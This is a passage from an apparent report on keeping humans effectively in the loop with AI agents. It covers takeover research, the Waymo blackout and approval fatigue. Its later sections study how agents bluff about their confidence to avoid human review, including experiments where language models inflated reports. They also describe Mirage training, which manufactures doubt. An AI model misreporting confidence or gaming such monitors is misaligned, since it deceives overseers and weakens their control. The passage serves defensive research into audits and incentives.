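Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people lost attention within about half an hour when watching a display on which little happened. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires knowledge of the plant's current state, which operators pick up by controlling it. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and usually faces a fault that takes more skill to handle than normal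 running does. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. A user supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tool calls and reasoning, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, while also trying to get a job done. The paper cites research which found that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep the developers' skills fresh.

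Some of the evidence cited for lost skill is weak. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, which is little evidence of whether they could spot a dangerous command. A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more relevant. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI to find growths in some patients. In examinations without AI, the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

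Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, though they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a developer may still remember the command for restoring a database after losing track of which services depend on it.

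### Drivers with seconds to respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until an alarm tells the driver to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had been through a takeover before.

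The slowest drivers matter most to a designer, but an average doesn't show how long they take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. The UN rule's ten-second wait before a minimum risk manoeuvre exists to give slow drivers more time.

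People can respond quickly but still perform poorly. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less warning acted sooner, but they braked more and checked less often for traffic beside them. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the steering after the automation switched off. An evaluator who recorded only when drivers' hands touched the wheel would have missed most of these problems.

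Attention doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. They had seen it but apparently expected the car to avoid it.

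Reaction time matters much less with software agents, because an agent that holds a command can usually wait several minutes while a person reads the file and checks the facts. Victor and colleagues' result applies more readily to them. A reviewer who has seen an agent make 500 sensible decisions may read the 501st command, understand every word and still assume that the agent has a good reason for it.

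### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic stall protection. The captain was on a rest break, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and fell. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

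The original fault in the readings lasted less than a minute, according to the 2012 report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Holding the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady would have kept it flying in the meantime. But the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading, because the computers treated measured speeds below 60 knots as invalid and silenced it. Lowering the nose, the right response, could therefore set it off again.

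The trigger worked as intended. It stopped the autopilot when the sensors disagreed, which is a reasonable signal of uncertainty. But the pilots had to rely on the same faulty instruments, and they lost an automatic protection when they most needed it. A handover from an AI agent can fail in the same way if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary or the same out-of-date list of services the agent used. The request should show which facts conflict and which the reviewer can still trust. Any safeguard that doesn't depend on the doubtful facts, such as a delay on deletions, should stay in place after the person takes over.

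### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding and waits at the intersection until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller outages.

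Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission is the most detailed account of the day. Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up the removal of its cars.

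Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also gives the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of stalled cars, though many cars must have stopped more than once.

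According to Waymo, the 1,593 stops include some caused by heavy traffic, erratic drivers and ordinary road conditions rather than dark signals. Waymo also says that nobody can be sure the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing doesn't include the number of stops in which a car was waiting for an answer, so it can't be used to work out how much of the disruption the queue caused.

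*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation and at a second fire, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The substation incident happened at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so answering requests faster would not have prevented every incident.

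Emergency dispatchers then made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They had little time to spare, because calls to the emergency number were about 40% above average that day. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo representative who later told a city hearing that "we did not perform well".

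### Why the requests came together

Waymo's remote employees work as a shared pool rather than each covering a fixed set of cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that a car's request goes to any free employee with the right certification, who answers within seconds on average. Usually, the car resolves the problem before the answer arrives. Waymo plans its staffing from records of how many requests come in by city and time of day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote employees were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo hasn't published the number on duty during the blackout.

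Sharing staff works well if the cars need help for unrelated reasons. The average number of employees busy at any moment is

cars × time per answer / time between one car's requests.

Suppose that each of the 829 cars asks for help every 100 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about 4 employees are busy (829 × 0.5 / 100). If the requests are independent, they rarely bunch together, so ten employees are enough more than 99% of the time.

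In a blackout, requests for help are no longer independent, because one cause affects every car in the area. If each car requests help every 10 minutes, the requests occupy about 41 people, and if the interval is 5 minutes, they occupy about 83, more than Waymo later had on duty worldwide. These rates are only illustrations, as the real ones are secret. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to say how often remote staff help their cars (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

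Even with too few staff, the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each car drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request. With 70 employees answering 140 requests a minute, each of the 829 cars gets an answer every 829 / 140 = 5.9 minutes, so it waits about 55 seconds each time. If only 35 employees are free, because the others are helping cars elsewhere or lack the right certification, each car gets an answer every 11.8 minutes and waits nearly seven minutes, more than seven times as long.

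The same event also made each delayed reply more harmful. In normal traffic, a car can often resolve the uncertainty without help and drive on, but a car that had requested confirmation at a dark signal stood still and blocked other traffic until someone replied.

Software agents share causes of failure too. If a company's agents all use one cloud provider and the provider has an outage, they will hit the same errors within minutes. An expired credential or a faulty update to the language model could have the same effect. The engineers who normally answer the agents' questions are likely to be busy with the outage, as San Francisco's dispatchers were with the blackout. An operator who bases staffing on the average number of escalations per day will have too few people when many agents escalate at once.

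### Wrong answers and approval fatigue

People who respond promptly can still give the wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote employee to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop, and it might have stayed stopped without the handover. Waymo's cars can reject advice that they assess as unsafe, but this car did not reject the employee's answer.

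The usual problem among users of software agents is approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

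Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives clearer evidence of fatigue. Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode caught 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

This decline changes when a handover is worthwhile. In the first section's example, a failure costs 1,000 and a person's time costs 20. A reviewer who catches 17% of failures is then worth calling only if the action's chance of failure exceeds 20 / (0.17 × 1,000), or about 12%. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the threshold is 40%. Each unnecessary prompt therefore makes the next one less useful, and a threshold that suits the first hour of work will be far too low by the afternoon.

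Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rules to approve commands automatically, and almost all of those rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

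Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, even though they also approve more actions automatically. This is the best evidence that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The interruptions also don't show that users would notice one dangerous command among hundreds.

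Longer runs will make watching harder. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The later figure exceeds the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described. Over a similar period, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good for productivity, but the staff get less practice at stepping in.

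Automated checks may work better than review by tired people. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which leaves them with the rare and difficult cases that Bainbridge worried about.

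### Fewer calls and safer waiting

The most effective remedy is to ask a shared question only once. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so they request fewer confirmations. It also has an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. A company with 200 agents stuck on the same expired credential could group their requests so that one engineer decides for all of them. A wrong answer would then affect every agent, so a group decision deserves slower, more careful review than a single request.

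Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different kind of batching, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the user reviews all the changes together. This spares the user dozens of small interruptions and lets them see how the changes fit together, but it doesn't suit actions that can't be undone.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to keep reviewers alert and competent: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would give the operator an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate, which the handover rule depends on but few operators have. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results. They draw these measures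 from research into automation and other AI tools, and leave testing how well they work with agents to future research.

Advance warning gives people some of the time that Bainbridge's operators spent getting a feel for the plant. The preparatory notifications described in the section on feedback loops give one operator this warning. For a whole fleet, it can come from a weather forecast. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city on November 18, 2026, after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets had caused traffic jams. Before the next storms, Waymo suspended all service there in advance, starting at 4 a.m. on November 23, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo gave up a lot of rides during the second pause, but its cars didn't need human help while they were off the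 road.

If a queue forms anyway, triage can protect urgent cases. A car in front of an ambulance should get an answer before one on an empty side street, and an agent that has stopped halfway through a database migration should come before one that wants to rename a file. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created a triage system and given hotline staff more training. California now requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and lets local emergency officials issue electronic orders to clear an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Triage doesn't reduce the total work, though, so less urgent cases wait longer.

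A California bill, SB 1246, would set ratios of remote operators to driverless cars, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. Any fixed ratio has to assume how often the cars will ask for help. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 employees can serve 7,000 cars that each ask every 50 minutes, but only 700 that each ask every 5 minutes. A company can instead limit the work based on response times, for instance by starting no new rides or agent tasks once the average answer takes more than a minute. In the blackout, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. An automatic limit could have stopped new trips much sooner, although the cars already on the road would still have needed somewhere to go.

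The safety of those cars depends on what they do while they wait. Several companies told the Senate office that their cars pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. As the office notes in its report, this assumes a car can get off the road without help. The connection may fail, or the request may arrive when nobody is free to read it. A time limit on the answer can cover both cases, provided the car can still reach a safe place when the time runs out. The car would therefore have to ask before it enters the intersection, while it can still turn off or park. An agent should likewise ask before it starts a step that it can't safely leave unfinished, then hold that step and continue with reversible work until someone replies. The power-plant model could recommend calling operators even when they would probably fail, because a server started automatically if they did. With a fallback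 like that, a late answer causes some delay, and the operator can give the reviewer time to think.

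## What happens when the agent gains by misreporting its confidence

When a monitor uses an agent's stated confidence to decide whether to hand control to a human, the agent can gain by overstating it. The gain might be a fee for the company that provides the agent, or a reward in training for finishing tasks without interruption. This problem is separate from ordinary overconfidence, because an agent could know its chance of success exactly and still report a higher one.

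### Confidence as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when the sender and receiver want similar things. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer and eventually convey nothing.

If an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent gains most when the user believes a figure 0.1 above the truth, the user can't rely on exact figures. The agent would add 0.1 to each one, the user would learn to subtract it, and the agent would then add more. But the agent can still credibly report "low" when its chance is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The user then estimates the chance at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the averages of the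 two ranges. At a chance of exactly 0.3, the agent gains most if the user believes 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so either word serves it equally well. It does better with "low" below that point and "high" above it. If the agent gains most from a belief 0.25 or more above the truth, no such dividing line exists and the user learns nothing from the report.

An agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates is an extreme case, because it gains from delegation however likely it is to fail. Unrestrained, it would always report high confidence, and a sensible user would ignore its reports. It might exaggerate less if failures damaged its reputation, or if someone penalised it for inaccurate reports.

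### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, examine whether reputation is enough to make an agent report its confidence honestly. In each of the game's two rounds, the user can do a task herself, which always works, or pay the agent to try it. The agent privately learns its chance of success, which is high for an easy task and low for a hard one, and reports one of those two figures.

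In the version used for the experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, her own effort counts as a loss of 0.50, and the agent's fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. If its chance of success is p, delegating is worth p − 0.10 to the user and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate when p is above 0.60.

An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees over the two rounds. Agents also differ in ability. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The user can't observe honesty or ability directly. Her beliefs about both, which she updates after each round, are the agent's reputation. She sees how well the agent performs only when she delegates, so an agent that gets her to turn it down also hides evidence about itself.

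### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes that every agent is honest. The user then takes a report of high confidence to mean that the task is easy, and attributes any failure to bad luck, since agents fail on 15% of easy tasks anyway. A strategic agent can therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, and keep its reputation even if it fails. Arghal and colleagues prove for both rounds that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

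In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task. Delegating may still be worthwhile for the user. If she thinks that half of all tasks are easy and half of all agents are honest, she can expect high reports on all of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, so two-thirds of high reports are for easy tasks. The chance of success after a high report is then 62%, just enough to justify delegating. If she thinks that only 40% of agents are honest, the chance falls to 59% and she does the task herself.

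In the first round, the agent has to weigh the present fee against the next one. Its behaviour depends on how easily it could lose the user's trust:

- If its reputation is robust, the user would still trust it after a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task.
- If its reputation is fragile, one failure would end her trust. It bluffs on every hard task if it cares enough about the present fee, and on some of them otherwise.
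- If its reputation is exposed, she would stop trusting it after any high report that led her to delegate, even if the task succeeded. It bluffs on every hard task if the present fee matters more to it than the next one, and on some of them otherwise.

An agent's reputation is fragile with a user who thinks that half of agents are honest and half are able. If strategic agents bluff on every hard task, a single failure cuts her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to the present fee and 1 − w the weight it gives to the next. A bluff always earns the present fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one, so the agent bluffs every time if w > 0.85(1 − w), or w > 0.46.

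An agent that cares more about the future still won't always report its confidence honestly. If it never bluffed, the user would again put failures down to bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty. In the simplest case, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it. In that case, a more patient agent bluffs just as often, and only the rate at which the user forgives failures changes. The more she trusts the agent at the start, the more it bluffs. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will report honestly because it has a good record or a long-term interest in the relationship.

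### When feigned doubt pays

A strategic agent might also report low confidence on an easy task. In this game, that makes sense for the agent only if the user treats a low-confidence report at least as favourably as a high-confidence one. The user has no reason to do so while most agents are honest, because honest agents report high confidence on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that this kind of misreporting can occur only if the user believes honest agents are a minority. In that case, strategic agents report their easy tasks as hard and some of their hard tasks as easy, which partly reverses the meaning of the reports.

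Few real users are likely to take an agent's confidence report to mean its opposite. Feigned doubt is much more plausible when the agent could lose something by accepting a task, such as by being fined if it fails.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. For each of 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee, they asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

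The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where it had only a 15% chance of success. It rarely feigned doubt, and reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 combinations where the present fee had the most weight and a strategic agent should bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how much the user trusted it. When the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average.

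The 56% bluffing rate also depends on the wording of the prompt, which asked the model to write down the expected payoffs of both reports before choosing. Four other prompts for the same game produced rates between 62% and 86%.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, once with no game and once as the agent in the first round.

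| | Without the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled in the game, with nearly two-thirds of the increase coming from less accurate answers and only a third from higher reported confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't determine why the model's accuracy fell. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also narrowed, which is a bigger problem for a monitor than overconfidence because remapping the scores can't restore a lost ranking of the answers. The model reported a confidence of exactly 1.0 for 56% of the questions in the game.

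These experiments show that a model will misreport its confidence when it has a reason to. The prompt told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its fees, so the results don't show how often deployed agents have such a goal. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, and they used a formula to simulate a user who updates beliefs perfectly. Their theory covers only two rounds, whereas an operator could compare an agent's reports with its results over hundreds of tasks, which would make some bluffs easier to catch.

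### What misreporting costs the user

With these payoffs, delegating an easy task leaves the user 0.25 better off on average than doing it herself. Delegating a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off on average, so one successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two easy tasks.

Arghal and colleagues calculated from the measured bluffing rates that a user who believes every report loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she knows how often the agent bluffs and how common each type of agent is, she can recover only 29% of that loss. She can't recover the rest because a bluff looks the same as an honest high report, so she has to accept both or reject both, and rejecting both gives up the benefit of delegating easy tasks. If an honest agent would have saved her 100 hours, she saves 32 hours by believing every report and about 52 if she allows for bluffing.

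The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round. The experiment didn't measure this, and about two-thirds of the loss comes from that round. However, the 68% figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing. With the most manipulative prompt, the loss was 85%.

A larger share of able agents reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes their reports is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. Even if all are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain.

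### Fining the agent for inaccurate reports

The user in the Confidence Game can't penalise the agent, but a developer or operator often can. An obvious penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, but it guarantees honesty only if the agent gains nothing else from its report.

Suppose a user delegates a task whenever the agent reports a chance of success of 0.8 or more. The agent earns a fee of 1 when she delegates, and she fines it k times the squared error of its report. If its true chance of success is 0.6 but it overstates this as 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, which averages 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Its expected payoff from overstating is therefore 1 − 0.28k. Its expected payoff from honestly reporting 0.6 depends on whether the user also scores reports on tasks she doesn't delegate.

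| True chance | Reports the user scores | Value of honesty | Value of misreporting | Honesty pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Delegated tasks only | 0 | 1 − 0.28k | k is above 3.6 |
| 0.6 | All tasks | −0.24k | 1 − 0.28k | k is above 25 |
| 0.9 | Delegated tasks only | 1 − 0.09k | 0 | k is below 11.1 |
| 0.9 | All tasks | 1 − 0.09k | about −0.10k | Always |

If the user scores only delegated tasks, a small fine is enough to stop the agent from bluffing, because it can avoid the fine by reporting low confidence. But a large fine gives good agents a reason to do the same. When k is above about 11, an agent with a 90% chance of success does better by reporting low confidence and leaving the work to the user. In this example, a k of 6.25 separates the agents correctly at an 80% chance of success. With a k of 5, agents with chances between 73% and 80% bluff, and with a k of 8, those between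 80% and 85% underreport their confidence. The right k is proportional to the fee, so the user has to know how much the agent values being given the task.

If she scores every task, the agent no longer gains by feigning doubt, but bluffing becomes harder to stop. Overstating a chance of p as 0.8 adds only k(0.8 − p)² to the expected fine, which is tiny when p is close to 0.8. With a k of 100, agents with chances between 0.70 and 0.8 still bluff, and even with a k of 10,000, those between 0.79 and 0.8 do. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent just below a fixed threshold gains by exaggerating, whatever the size of the fine.

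### Raising the bar or cancelling the gain

An overseer can also anticipate the exaggeration. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an overseer who both scores an agent's reports and uses them to decide whether to let it act. They prove that if approval depends on the report in a way that separates good risks from bad ones, some agents will have a reason to misreport. But the overseer can calculate how much they will misreport and adjust the approval threshold to account for it.

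In the example, suppose k is 100 and the user scores every task. An agent with a chance of 0.8 will overstate it by up to 0.1 to earn the fee, because the penalty for overstating by 0.1 is 100 × 0.1² = 1, which equals the fee. If the user delegates only at reports of 0.9 or more, every agent with a chance above 0.8 will report at least 0.9, and no agent with a chance below 0.8 will. No agent then reports a chance between 0.8 and 0.9, but the user makes the same decisions as if she knew the true chances. This requires a k above 25, since otherwise the threshold for delegating would have to be 1 or higher.

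The inflated numbers do no harm if the user discards them after her decision, but they do if someone else relies on them, such as a clinician who reads a triage score. Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the overseer and the agent interact only once, and that the overseer knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If the fee is really worth 2 to the agent, a bar of 0.9 lets through agents with chances as low as 0.76.

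A user can cancel the agent's stake in the decision instead of allowing for it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the mayor knows how large the benefit is, she can adjust the forecaster's pay so that the forecaster is equally well off with either venue, apart from a score for accuracy. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly.

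In the delegation example, the user does this by taking back the fee of 1 each time she delegates. Any positive k then makes honesty the agent's best strategy, provided she scores every task. If she doesn't know the agent's stake exactly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier shows that smaller errors in her estimate leave less room for misreporting. With a k of 25 and no compensation, agents whose chance of success is above 0.60 bluff. If she cancels 90% of the agent's stake, only those above 0.74 do.

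Zhou and colleagues tested fines and compensation on language models. Six agents, based on two sizes of Qwen3 and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places, and a coordinator chose the two that stated the highest confidence. Agents stated confidence 0.218 higher on average when competing for selection than when asked neutrally, and 95.8% of eligible agents inflated their reports enough to cross the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

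In a separate test, software showed the models the expected payoff of each possible report and let them choose. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. When the payments also cancelled the benefit of being selected, 2.1% did. A version that also charged agents for displacing better candidates reduced this to 0.8%, but it produced the ideal selection 85.5% of the time, down from 92.5%. Models that can calculate their payoffs may therefore exploit an imperfect penalty more thoroughly and respond better to one that removes the gain from misreporting.

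Compensation is harder to apply to an agent that someone else has trained. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that such an agent has no budget, and an overseer can't deduct from a reward that training has already fixed. The developer could build the compensation into training, but an operator who buys the finished agent can only guess what it values.

### Checking what the agent would have done

Scoring every task is difficult in practice, because nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded at a task that the user did herself.

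Economists have the same problem with decision markets, in which forecasters predict the result of each available action and an organisation then chooses one. Nobody can score the forecasts for the actions it rejects. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the organisation always chooses the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule always rewards truthful forecasters. Choosing at random can reward honesty if every action has some chance of being taken. But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the organisation must then sometimes choose an action it expects to be worse. That paper suggests having forecasters predict a proxy for the result, one that is observable whichever action the organisation takes.

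*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters that might steer a decision towards whatever is easiest to predict. It proposes a zero-sum contest, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, so no forecaster benefits from making the result easier for everyone to predict. The contest doesn't by itself remove a forecaster's stake in the decision, such as a fee for being chosen.

For AI agents, a random choice would sometimes let an agent proceed after it has reported low confidence. That may be acceptable for a draft report but not for deleting a database. A safer alternative is to have the agent attempt a random sample of the declined tasks in a sandbox.

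Zhou and colleagues show how such random audits can preserve the incentive to be honest. Their system checks each agent's work with a probability fixed in advance, whether or not the coordinator selected it, and divides the score by that probability. If it audits one report in ten, each fine is ten times as large, so the average fine and the agent's best report are the same as if it audited every report.

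However, individual fines vary much more when the user checks only some tasks. With a k of 100, an agent that honestly reports 0.9 and then fails is fined 81 if the user checks every task. If she checks one in ten, the fine is 810 when she checks that task and zero otherwise. The theory assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. A risk-averse agent might misreport its confidence to reduce the largest fines, and a developer who used such scores in training would get a noisier signal.

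*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) instead makes an audit more likely as the agent claims more competence, once the claim passes a certain level. This saves effort on modest claims, but it can't be combined with Zhou and colleagues' guarantee, which requires an audit rate that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

Audits also need enough cases to reveal a pattern. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so catching an agent that inflates its confidence by 0.05 takes about four times as many cases as catching one that inflates it by 0.10. An operator can collect enough cases for routine code changes, but rarely for deletions of production data, so those deletions still need a permission gate.

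### Providers that manufacture doubt

The company behind a model may also benefit when the model understates its confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender has its model report uncertainty about them, then sends them through a slow review with extra requirements until many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender appears cautious.

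To show that this is feasible, the researchers developed Mirage, a training method that lowers a model's confidence for a chosen group but keeps the correct answer as the most likely one. On a set of loan records, they targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before Mirage training and 91.8% after, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the change. For the targeted group, the model was still right about 94% of the time, although Mirage trains it towards a confidence of only 60%.

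Calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model is right more often than its confidence implies. In the loan example, the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029. The average was still small because the group was small, but the error was 0.114 among predictions at the confidence level Mirage targeted. The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, therefore tests each range of confidence separately.

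1. An auditor supplies reference cases with known answers.
2. The provider commits to one model, so that it can't substitute another during the audit.
3. The provider runs the model on the cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the results are genuine, without revealing the model itself.
4. The proof also shows whether the gap between confidence and accuracy stays below an agreed limit in every range.

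The check took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. A larger model that estimates age from photographs would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases. Language models are far larger than either, so auditing an AI agent this way would need much faster proofs or a small set of reference cases.

An agent can fail the check without any bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. It can also pass while deliberately misreporting its confidence for a group that the reference cases barely cover. An auditor who suspects that an agent hands one kind of customer's work back to humans too readily therefore needs plenty of reference cases from those customers.

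## How training and interventions change the signal

Training can make an agent's uncertainty signal misleading even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Training reinforces whatever earned more reward, and this can change what the monitor measures. The agent may learn to ask for help less often because asking lowers its reward. Training may also shift the internal quantities that the monitor uses as its signal, such as token probabilities. Or the agent may come to prefer situations in which the monitor doesn't intervene.

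### Learning to ask less

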